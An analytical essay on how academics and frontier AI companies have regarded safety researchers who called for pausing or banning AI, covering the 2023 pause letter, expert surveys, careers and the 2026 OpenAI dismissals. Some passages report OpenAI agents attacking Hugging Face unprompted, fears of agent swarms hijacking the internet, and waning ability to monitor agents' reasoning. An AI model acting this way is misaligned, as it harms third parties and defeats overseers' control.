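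The letter's signatories falsely included the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. LeCun replied that he had not signed and disagreed with the letter's premise. PC Gamer reported that the Institute then began verifying each new signature. In the discussion thread *FLI open letter pause giant AI experiments*, supporters also worried about the false names. In a joint online broadcast on 7 April, LeCun and Ng argued against the pause. LeCun, who also disputed the letter's forecast, likened the pause to obscurantism.

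LeCun's criticism became more personal in October 2023, when he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying to capture regulation, and told Tegmark that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open AI research. That month, Ng accused large technology companies of spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source software. Both men treated the companies as dishonest, but LeCun treated the three scientists as naive, which is a criticism of their political judgement and leaves their scientific reputation largely alone.

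Joanna Bryson, who teaches ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, also criticised mainly companies. *OpenAI reveals the anti-regulatory intent of its regulatory disinformation* (Bryson, 2023) responds to a proposal by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and two colleagues for governing superintelligence. They wanted governments to exempt AI below a certain level of capability from burdensome licences and audits. Bryson read the proposal as a bid to keep control of the market with governments' help, and thought superintelligence was a misdirection. She later called the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement "openly regulatory interference" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Measuring the Machine*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Sydney). Neither comment was about the pause letter, but safety researchers may attract the same suspicion if their warnings sound like Altman's.

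Other academics rejected the pause without criticizing the people who wanted it. Urs Gasser, an expert on technology governance at the Technical University of Munich, said in TUM's *A freeze in training artificial intelligence won't help* (2023) that he preferred comprehensive risk management and something like a technical inspection agency for AI. He thought the letter was taking up attention that other questions needed.

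Samuel (2023), in *Response to the March 2023 'Pause Giant AI Experiments'*, was more pointed. He put "experts" in quotation marks, called the dangers unproven, and was surprised that "exceptionally intelligent persons" such as Bengio and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, had signed. His surprise shows that he admired them. The letter may have lowered his opinion of them a little, but he still treated it as a lapse.

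### Suspicion about motives

Critics also suspected that signatories stood to gain from the pause. Diomidis Spinellis, a professor of software engineering, agreed that AI could destroy jobs, spread misinformation and escape control. But in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, he argued that the pause would mainly restrict OpenAI and give other companies time to catch up, including many that employed signatories. The Future of Life Institute answered a similar worry about rival countries by saying that six months is too short for anyone to catch up. If that is right, it weakens Spinellis's charge, but it also makes the pause look less useful, since its supporters had to believe that six months was long enough to write shared safety protocols.

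Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer, explained his decision to sign in *Why I Signed The "Pause" Letter* (O'Callahan, 2023). He wrote that he was no fan of Musk or the Institute, and that he was not trying to build hype or give academics time to publish papers. He associated the last suspicion with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom he told "this one's beneath you". The remark suggests that he still respected Aaronson, so at least some of this suspicion was between people on fairly good terms.

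In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, Bengio wrote that he had signed the letter to alert the public, and that companies were speeding up at the expense of caution and ethics. He said he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier, before the unexpected acceleration. He thus presented his signature as a response to new evidence, so readers who had thought of him as a cautious scientist could go on doing so.

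Many signatories did not hold the views that critics attributed to them. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, interviewed a sample of the letter's early expert signatories and had each of them approve the write-up. Relatively few saw AI as a looming threat to humanity. Many did not expect the pause to happen and had signed to draw attention to the speed of commercial competition. The study was coursework without peer review, and people who agree to interviews may be more moderate than those who don't. Still, it suggests that some of the hostility in 2023 was stigma by association with the Future of Life Institute and its reputation for longtermism.

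The letter's wording encouraged this. Zvi, in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, noted that it combined worries about propaganda and lost jobs with the fear of losing control of the future. He was confident that the Institute had done so on purpose, since a pause would help with both. The combination attracted people who would never have signed a letter about extinction, but it also let critics hold every signatory responsible for the letter's most alarming sentence. The philosopher Seth Lazar signed it, according to Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023). Two months later he co-wrote an article asking whether avoiding extinction from AI was really an urgent priority.

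Not everyone who worked on present harms rejected the letter. A former Google employee who left in 2020 to study responsible AI defended slowing down in *I used to work at Google and now I'm an AI researcher*, published in The Conversation. Murray (2023) reported that Pierre Baldi and Padhraic Smyth, computer scientists at the University of California, Irvine, also backed the letter.

### Grievances older than the letter

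*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) treats the reaction to the pause letter as a sign of a developing conflict between two distinct groups. It calls them Ethics and Alignment, capitalized to mark them as stereotypes. The stereotypical Ethics camp cares about bias, inequality and the treatment of workers, and thinks AI is overhyped, while the stereotypical Alignment camp cares about extinction and thinks the excitement is justified. The essay mainly argues that these labels fit few real people and that the media have exaggerated the conflict. It is still one of the fullest accounts of each side's complaints about the other.

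People in the Ethics camp complained that Alignment researchers dismissed their expertise and attracted money and attention that were needed to address present harms. They also saw poor scholarship, such as loose comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons. Some had lost their jobs for raising concerns, often at companies that now invest heavily in alignment. Google, for example, fired Mitchell in 2021, a few months after Gebru left in a dispute over the Stochastic Parrots paper. Gebru says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned.

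People in the Alignment camp complained that Ethics researchers insulted them with words such as "fearmongering", or compared their beliefs to a religion, without refuting the argument about uncontrollable AI. They thought it unfair to trace all their concerns to racism or eugenics. They also said that colleagues punished them for speaking in good faith. The essay quotes a remark published in the Wall Street Journal in 2023 about a taboo under which people who voiced such fears could expect mockery and worse job prospects. This claim about standing comes from the people affected, and the essay gives no case of a lost job or a rejected paper to support it.

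Most of these complaints are older than the pause letter. In 2019 the historian David Brock mocked "wishful worries", problems that would be nice to have compared with those people face now. Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued in a 2020 paper that researchers should stop dividing AI's harms into near-term and long-term. The philosopher Émile Torres attacked longtermism in two magazine essays in 2021, and a Vox headline of August 2022 described two deeply divided factions working on AI's dangers. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist, argued in 2021 that alarm about superintelligence distracted from the damage AI was already doing, and he signed the pause letter two years later.

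Other complaints began only in 2023, when critics objected to the influence of people worried about extinction on the British government and in Washington, and to the way talk of extinction helped companies shape regulation and attract investment. These complaints would have arisen even if nobody had asked for a pause.

The two groups also had different ways of arguing. The essay includes anecdotes of Alignment people attending Ethics conferences and asking researchers very directly why they dismissed the risk of uncontrollable AI. The questioners probably saw this as ordinary debate, but the Ethics researchers felt interrogated and trusted them less afterward. The essay omits some references to protect individuals, so outsiders cannot check every incident behind the complaints.

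Publication records are consistent with an older separation between safety and ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They sorted the papers by keyword and looked at who had written with whom. About 83% of collaborations linked authors in the same category, far more than when they shuffled the labels at random. About 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two fields. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within a category rose to almost 91%.

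The two fields are less separate than the headline figure suggests. By the study's own keyword count, 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had done some work on each side. Roytburg and Miller also count safety broadly, including work on robustness that has nothing to do with extinction. The figures show distance between the fields but not contempt, because people choose co-authors for many reasons besides respect. The pooled figures also don't show whether the gap widened after March 2023. Roytburg and Miller cite broad support for the pause letter as evidence of what the two communities share, while *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* begins with the letter as the event that exposed the communities' quarrel. Both can be true, because many people on each side wanted companies to slow down and still distrusted each other's reasons.

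### Looking back from 2026

Rebecca Johnson, who wrote the Sydney thesis, had worked on AI ethics as an intern at Google, and she blames the quarrel on different ideas of how to study AI. She says safety researchers tend to judge a system by what it does, while ethics researchers tend to judge it by the people and institutions that shape it. She recalls that critics accused prominent signatories of trying to shut out competitors, and that some called them "X-riskers" or "Doomers". But she thinks most researchers on both sides mean well, and that it is unreasonable to treat either side as less moral. Her account is far gentler than the March 2023 statement, but it is not purely a later reassessment, because a shorter version of the chapter appeared in 2024.

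Johnson groups the Institute's letter and the Center for AI Safety's statement as "the Pause letters", although the statement didn't ask for a pause. She repeats the charge that some leading signatories could have paused their own companies' work, which fits the chief executives who signed the statement much better than the people who signed the March letter. If ethics researchers remember the two documents as one and resent both, the forecast of danger probably offended them more than the demand for a pause did. This comparison is imperfect because the March letter had already angered many of them when the statement came out.

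The October 2025 statement on superintelligence asked for a prohibition, and eminent scientists signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time, Bengio and Hinton, among the first 50,000 or so signatories. Hinton had not signed the pause letter, and as a Nobel laureate since 2024 he had little to lose by signing this one. Russell signed again, but wrote that the proposal was not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense, only a requirement for adequate safety measures. He evidently thought that the word "ban" could still put people off.

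Neither LeCun nor Ng signed. The objections both made in 2023 would apply equally to a prohibition, but the list of signatories does not show whether they refused to sign or why.

Some recent research on the two fields is more conciliatory. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) cites work by Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who distinguish four ways ethics and safety researchers deal with each other. They may confront each other, ignore each other, work side by side without mixing, or criticise each other while looking for common ground. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend the last approach. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) suggests joint doctoral programmes and shared standards for peer review. It points to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI as a recent attempt to bring the two fields together, but leaves aside the disagreement about longtermism,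 which the Stochastic Parrots authors cared about most.

People who write papers about reconciliation are likely to want it, so this literature may make relations look better than they are. Both papers also appeared before Sobel and Sanders introduced their bills in September 2026, so neither can show whether the bills have changed how academics regard the researchers who support them.

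## What do surveys and careers show about safety researchers' standing in academia?

Most machine learning academics never responded publicly to the calls to stop, so the arguments of 2023 show only the views of a vocal few. Surveys include some of the others, and careers show what students, departments and journals chose. Both kinds of evidence are indirect. Alignment researchers also had a poor reputation in universities long before March 2023, and any damage from the calls was in addition to that.

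### Alignment's reputation before 2023

According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, modern alignment research grew out of Yudkowsky's work. Many prominent researchers credit his writing on existential risk and his Harry Potter fan fiction with drawing them into the field. Established academics were slow to take up the subject. In a 2003 paper, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the thought experiment of an AI that cares only about making paperclips, and Russell founded a centre for alignment research at Berkeley in 2016.

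David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal who works on existential risk, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment, and researchers worried about existential risk more broadly, as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared the attitude to the suspicion people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Both were speaking in about 2025, after the subject had become fashionable, and may have exaggerated how unpopular it used to be.

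An older survey found something similar, though. In 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran the first of its surveys of authors at leading AI conferences. More than 60% of respondents gave low priority to the problem Russell had been warning about, that a very capable AI might pursue badly chosen goals. That is closer to indifference than contempt, but it would have given a young academic reason to avoid the problem as a thesis topic.

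### Support for safety research from 2016 to 2024

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2022, 2023 and 2024, with 738, 2,778 and 1,580 respondents (AI Impacts, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). The questions hardly changed, so the answers can be compared over time. Almost all the 2023 questions were identical to those in both earlier rounds (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023).

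Two of the survey rounds happen to fall on either side of the pause letter. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that the 2022 survey ran from June to August, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the 2023 survey ran in October, about six months after the letter. In 2023, 70% of respondents wanted society to give more priority to research that reduces the risks of AI, about the same share as in 2022. In both years about a third wanted "much more" priority, over twice the share in 2016.

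Support grew before the public letters, then stayed level through the year of the pause letter, Yudkowsky's TIME article and the extinction statement. This is the closest the literature comes to a before-and-after measurement, and it makes a collapse in academic support for safety work very unlikely. It also gives no sign that the letters increased support, and they could have caused a small loss that the arrival of ChatGPT and GPT-4 hid. The 2023 round drew on six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the old and new venues held similar opinions.

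The latest survey round gave similar results. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports that 72% wanted more or much more safety research. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, the same month as the British and American bills, but collected the answers in December 2024. Because the answers predate both bills, the October 2025 statement and the intrusions of summer 2026, they cannot show how academics reacted to any demand for a ban.

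People who worry about AI may be more likely to answer such a survey. AI Impacts wrote to every author it could find, did not mention risk in the invitation and paid people to respond, and 15% did in 2023. In its methods *FAQ*, AI Impacts argues that safety researchers can't have driven the results, because only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had thought about the subject little or very little gave the same median probability of human extinction or something similar, 5%. That reasoning is sound for the risk estimates but weaker for the question about research priorities, because AI Impacts doesn't report the same check there.

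Survey response rates give a little evidence of safety researchers' standing. Academics who despise safety researchers might ignore their emails, and Grace knows of a few people who declined because of their opinions. A tiny informal poll suggested that this could explain about 10% of refusals. However, AI Impacts found that invitations with different logos and affiliations drew similar response rates. The response rate fell to 10% in the 2024 round, which could be due to lost goodwill or to fatigue with a questionnaire that many of the same people had received a year earlier.

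### Why support for the work is not respect for the people

A professor can want more safety research and still think badly of the people now doing it. She may even want more because she thinks the existing work is poor. The survey question also covers any research meant to reduce the risks of AI systems, including work on making image classifiers reliable or protecting medical data. Professors who answered "much more" could fill an AI safety post with someone who tests self-driving cars, and pass over an applicant who had signed the superintelligence statement, without contradicting their survey answers.

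Researchers' views on the speed of AI development bear more directly on the signatories' position. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers which global pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic. According to Portfolio, 34% chose faster, 29% the current pace and 34% slower. The share who chose "much slower" had risen from 5% to 9% since 2023. About a third of these researchers therefore broadly agreed with the pause letter's signatories, while another third preferred faster development. Supporters of a ban were probably closer to the 9% who chose "much slower", although someone could want a ban on superintelligence and be content with the pace of other AI development.

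Researchers also differ on how much extinction matters compared with other problems. Portfolio mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. This is probably the 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which AI Impacts criticises for its 4% response rate. The two findings are compatible, because someone can put a 5% chance on catastrophe and still spend more time worrying about fake news. That person may also grow impatient with a colleague who talks only about catastrophe.

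A newer and much smaller poll suggests that opinion has moved towards the signatories. Cybernews, a technology news site, polled 103 AI researchers online from 1 to 9 October 2026. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, nearly 40% wanted to slow the most powerful models, 15.7% (about sixteen people) favoured a temporary suspension, and a quarter preferred the current pace. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that all the respondents had published or contributed to papers on AI, including preprints, a looser requirement than AI Impacts used. The poll also followed weeks of headlines about researchers leaving Anthropic in alarm. It supports little more than the conclusion that wanting a pause was no longer eccentric among AI researchers by that autumn.

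### Field's survey of 111 experts

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field looked more closely at what AI researchers believe and why. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field, then a fellow on a Cambridge programme about AI risk, emailed 1,090 people and received 111 replies. Most of those he invited had published at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. He also invited about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from his fellowship.

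Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), so an average of 3 is neutral. Field defined AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Five of the statements bear most closely on how academics see safety work:

| Statement in Field's survey | Share agreeing | Average, academics | Average, industry | Average, safety researchers |
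|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.29 | 1.86 | 2.14 |

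Few people agreed with the last statement, which is the closest Field came to asking about the value of safety researchers' work. Industry respondents, whose employers have the most to lose from delay, rejected it more firmly than academics did.

In the first two rows, 77% think researchers should be concerned and 43% think the risks are overstated, so at least 20% must think both. This group probably includes the people whose opinion of a ban advocate would be hardest to predict. They take the subject seriously but believe somebody is exaggerating it, and they could easily think that of a colleague who signs a statement about extinction.

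Respondents who knew less about alignment tended to worry less. About 63% of respondents, and 70% of academics, had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. People more familiar with the idea tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (r = -0.23, or about 5% of the variation in answers). The gap was clearer for "scalable oversight", the study of how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. Only 15% of those who knew the term well or fairly well thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

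Field suggests that much scepticism comes from not having read the research. If he is right, academics may underrate safety researchers because they don't know what the researchers do, and better explanations would help. But scepticism could equally be the reason they haven't read it, since people who find a subject silly seldom learn its vocabulary. Field's own experiment gives his explanation little support. He randomly assigned each participant one of four short passages, including a calm explanation by Russell, a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a news article that avoided the subject. Opinions barely changed after any of them. Only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

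Some respondents wrote scathing comments about how the passages made their arguments. One saw no evidence, only dramatic storytelling, and another compared the forecasts to those of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who extrapolated trends in computing power to predict human-level AI. Respondents found Russell's passage the most convincing. The differences between passages were small, but this fits the idea that academics listen more readily to a fellow academic.

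The sample limits what anyone can conclude from the survey. Field got replies from only a tenth of the people he emailed, and those interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. He reports that 9.3% of respondents were safety researchers, but every average in their column is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. Field asked when humanity should build AGI, and safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon" from options that included "never". But he didn't ask about people who campaign for a ban, or whether respondents would trust, hire or work with them.

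Academics also tend to doubt the forecasts that make a ban seem urgent. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews, held in August and September 2025, with 25 leading researchers from frontier developers and universities. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the developers' staff that it would lead to explosive growth in AI's abilities. Academics may therefore share the fears of people who signed calls for a ban but disagree with them about the timing.

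### Students, posts and papers

Young researchers' interest in the field has grown. Transformer reports that applications to the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS), which pairs people early in their careers with experienced mentors, rose roughly twentyfold in three years, and that the programme had become almost as hard to get into as Harvard. Those three years include the pause letter and most of the campaigning that followed it. Saphra called safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments and said that academia was not short of students.

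The rise in applications shows that calls to stop did not deter large numbers of students. Nobody knows how many would have applied otherwise, and students don't decide whom universities hire. Salaries may also attract many of them. The average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of what OpenAI typically pays its technical staff, according to Transformer, and safety training is one way into such companies. MATS is not a university programme, and much of its money comes from donors who worry about existential risk. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked in a 2024 paper that academics had turned to one popular kind of interpretability because students need advisers, funders need people to fund, and there is free pizza. An academic who supervises a safety thesis for those reasons does not necessarily admire the field's leading figures.

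Nobody seems to have counted how signatories and similar non-signatories have fared in academic hiring, and individual careers are hard to interpret. Krueger was a professor when he spoke to Transformer. By September 2026, the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) introduced him as chief executive of Evitable, a non-profit concerned with AI's risks to society as a whole. His job title alone doesn't show whether he gave up academic work, or whether anyone made it uncomfortable for him. Researchers leave universities for many reasons unconnected with petitions. Adam Gleave, who founded the safety research organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer that academic computer science isn't set up to support work on the largest models, and Krueger said many researchers feel they must join a company to study them.

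Journals and conferences publish safety work. The Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research, a mainstream journal, published Grace and colleagues' paper, including its questions about extinction, in October 2025. The programme of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) listed *Expert Survey*, in which 53 specialists rated 105 areas of technical safety research by importance and by how likely work on them was to succeed. In 2024, Science published an article on managing extreme AI risks whose authors included Bengio and Russell, who had both signed the pause letter a year earlier.

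Reviewers at the big machine learning conferences usually don't see authors' names, so accepted papers there show that the topic has become respectable but are little evidence of whether reviewers respect particular people. Publication in the journal Science is better evidence because its editors knew who wrote the article, but the writers included Hinton, Bengio and Russell, whom few editors would turn away.

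### Bengio

Bengio has signed every major call discussed so far, and governments have continued to trust him. The British government chose him in November 2023 to lead an international assessment of AI's capabilities and risks, about seven months after he signed the pause letter. He was still chair when the *International AI Safety Report 2026* appeared in February 2026, four months after he signed a demand to prohibit superintelligence. Staff from the UK's AI Security Institute and from Mila, his institute, ran the report's secretariat.

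He did not soften his views to keep the post. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him telling Canada's House of Commons in March 2026 that deploying models that could escape human control is unacceptable. In November, Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă* reported that he wanted developers to slow down the most advanced systems so society could prepare safeguards.

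The 2026 report has a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the chair's views, although he has ultimate responsibility for it. Such disclaimers are routine in official reports with many contributors, but this one also lets a government that refused to support a ban work with a chair who has called for one. Less famous researchers who sign the same statement, such as postdocs, rarely have an institution to explain that their papers and their politics are separate.

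Bengio's case shows that signing does not disqualify an eminent researcher from the most trusted positions. Governments chose him partly because he was worried, so his role may be better evidence of what ministers think of him than of what computer science professors do.

### Distrust without the ban

Many academics might distrust safety researchers for reasons unrelated to a ban. According to Transformer's article, the field has cut itself off by publishing on its own websites, hiring people its members already know, and depending on a small circle of donors. Many of these donors are tied to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. The largest, Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder, which makes the article's criticism of the field more credible, since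 that criticism was unlikely to please the funder.

Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they avoided the usual machine learning venues, and wrote up their answers in 2023. Some said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Others didn't know how to write papers for those venues, or were too busy and didn't want to. Much of their work appears instead on LessWrong, an online forum, or on the Alignment Forum, where even people who work on alignment for a living must win the trust of existing members before they can join. Krueger wrote that some confident claims on LessWrong lead established academics to conclude that its users don't know enough to recognise the gaps in their knowledge.

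Researchers who study language told the publication Transformer that newcomers to interpretability ignore earlier work and then rediscover its methods. Another group of researchers compared studies of "scheming", in which AI systems secretly work against their operators, with the discredited attempts of the 1970s to teach apes language. They pointed out that most of the scheming papers came from a small, close-knit set of authors who already believed that superintelligence might be near. These criticisms are about method and do not depend on the pause letter.

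The timing supports this explanation for the older distrust, because academics already thought alignment was fringe before anyone was asking governments to halt AI development. It also fits Bengio, who has kept his standing while signing petitions and publishing in ordinary scientific venues. But peer review can't fully explain the distrust. Most machine learning researchers now put their papers online before review, and reviewing in the field is so overloaded that ICML has had to condemn reviewers who hand the job to ChatGPT. If academics excuse this in one another, they may be citing peer review to justify a dislike of safety researchers that they already had.

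Insularity also doesn't easily explain the improvement since 2023. Safety researchers still live and work in the same few neighbourhoods, and LessWrong still matters to them, yet departments have become much more interested in their subject. AI's growing abilities are a more likely cause.

Even a careful study might not separate the two explanations, because a belief that superintelligence is close encourages people both to publish less in academic venues and to call for a ban. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that people who expect AGI within two years may feel they don't have time to write papers. Such people also have the strongest reason to demand a ban. An academic who distrusts them could be reacting to the missing papers, the petition or the forecast behind both. MIRI, which developed outside universities, is the extreme example. To separate the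 causes, researchers would need to compare signatories who publish in peer-reviewed venues with non-signatories who publish mostly on forums, and ask the same academics how much they trust each group.

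## Have frontier developers shut out researchers who call for a ban?

A frontier developer can damage a safety researcher's career more than a sceptical professor can, because it can fire her, block her papers or deny her access to the models she needs to study. Companies have done some of these things to researchers who criticised them. But the best-documented cases involve contact with outside auditors, worries about security and findings that made a company look bad, and none of these researchers is known for demanding a ban.

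### From the pause letter to pacing

In April 2023, Altman told an audience at MIT that the pause letter lacked technical nuance about where to pause. He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. A month later, he and two colleagues wrote in a proposal on governing superintelligence that stopping it would require "something like a global surveillance regime", which might still fail. He also signed the extinction statement that month, so he accepted that the danger might be extreme but thought a halt would be nearly impossible to enforce. Musk signed the pause letter in the same month that he incorporated his own AI company, xAI. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI did not sign the October 2025 statement.

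In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called on companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being told to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

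Amodei proposed three steps. Developers would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to check whether the companies kept their promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Amodei said that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

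Amodei gave the signatories of the 2023 letter little credit. He wrote that a pause "made little sense back then" because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, and researchers could not have used the extra time well. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair objection to a pause meant for studying alignment, but companies could have set up the letter's audited safety protocols while their models were still weak. Amodei's embedded evaluators, which came three and a half years later, are a version of the same idea.

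Altman agreed with Amodei almost at once and promised that OpenAI would adopt the evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk also endorsed the essay, but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. That is much weaker than what Amodei wanted, and it would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were running in an internal test.

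Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, also backed the effort, The Irish Times reported in an article first published by The New York Times. Two people who attended an OpenAI staff meeting said Altman was willing to slow down if rival companies did too. Each company had reasons not to go first. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Chinese companies had competitive models. Some in the industry also feared that an agreement to slow down could break competition law.

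Amodei still opposed a ban, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed the last point. He also outlined five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, pacing, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

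The speed limits bring Amodei closer to the ban campaign than his language suggests, because such a law would restrict a line of research in advance based on where it might lead. The two sides still differ, largely over the burden of proof. Signatories of the October 2025 statement want superintelligence banned until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. Amodei wants companies to continue under supervision unless they conclude that it can't be safe, and he has said little about what would lead Anthropic to that conclusion.

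It is also unclear how much of Amodei's opposition depends on China. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the companies closely, asked him whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. Mowshowitz suspects that Amodei would still say no. If he said yes, his disagreement with ban advocates would be about whether anyone could enforce a pause, which is the objection Altman raised in 2023.

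As a result, a safety researcher at one of these companies is now in agreement with her chief executive if she asks to slow down, though she still contradicts him if she asks for a ban.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three employees. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) identified them as safety team researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni and the team's programme manager Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

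OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information but did not say how, and each reported a different explanation. Korbak said his superiors told him, but not in writing, that the problem was how he communicated with METR, which he described as his job. Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said she had been given access to the account for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Balesni said the company told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied.

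All three had recently criticised the industry or their employer in public. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* quotes Balesni's post of 10 September, which put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10%, and a post the next day in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did. Wang had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* records her count of 1,385 other signatories. In the published accounts, signing this petition is the closest any of the three came to calling for a ban, and their chief executive had endorsed its request to slow down in general terms.

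The dispute is about whether OpenAI punished safety criticism, and the evidence is mixed. Korbak believes he lost his job because he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor its AI agents' reasoning. OpenAI's research leaders replied that the company does not fire people for raising concerns. They said their investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three researchers had described, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*.

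Several details favour the researchers' version. OpenAI gave no written reasons, at least in Korbak's case, and it dismissed three people at once, all of whom had pressed for more openness. The first reports also tied the dismissals to work with an outside evaluator, a link OpenAI did not repeat when it later spoke to Fortune.

However, many people at OpenAI had said similar things without losing their jobs that week. Julie Steele, another of its safety researchers, had said publicly in September that AI companies needed to slow down. Wang also confirms that there was an email incident, although she says she opened the message by accident and told an executive, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. OpenAI could still have used a real breach of its rules as an excuse, and outsiders can't tell whether it did until it describes the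 breach.

In a similar earlier case, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. He says it did so on a pretext after he took security concerns to the board. Mowshowitz finds his account credible, and notes that OpenAI told Aschenbrenner exactly which action it fired him for. Aschenbrenner's views were far from those of the ban campaign, and he went on to argue that the United States should build superintelligence before China does.

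These dismissals could still affect people who favour a ban. Korbak, Balesni and Wang wrote to OpenAI's board that the company's handling of the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. Cautious employees who don't know which conversations are allowed will probably avoid the outsiders their employer likes least, such as people campaigning to outlaw its main project. This is an inference, and nobody has described such a case.

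### Critics who keep their influence

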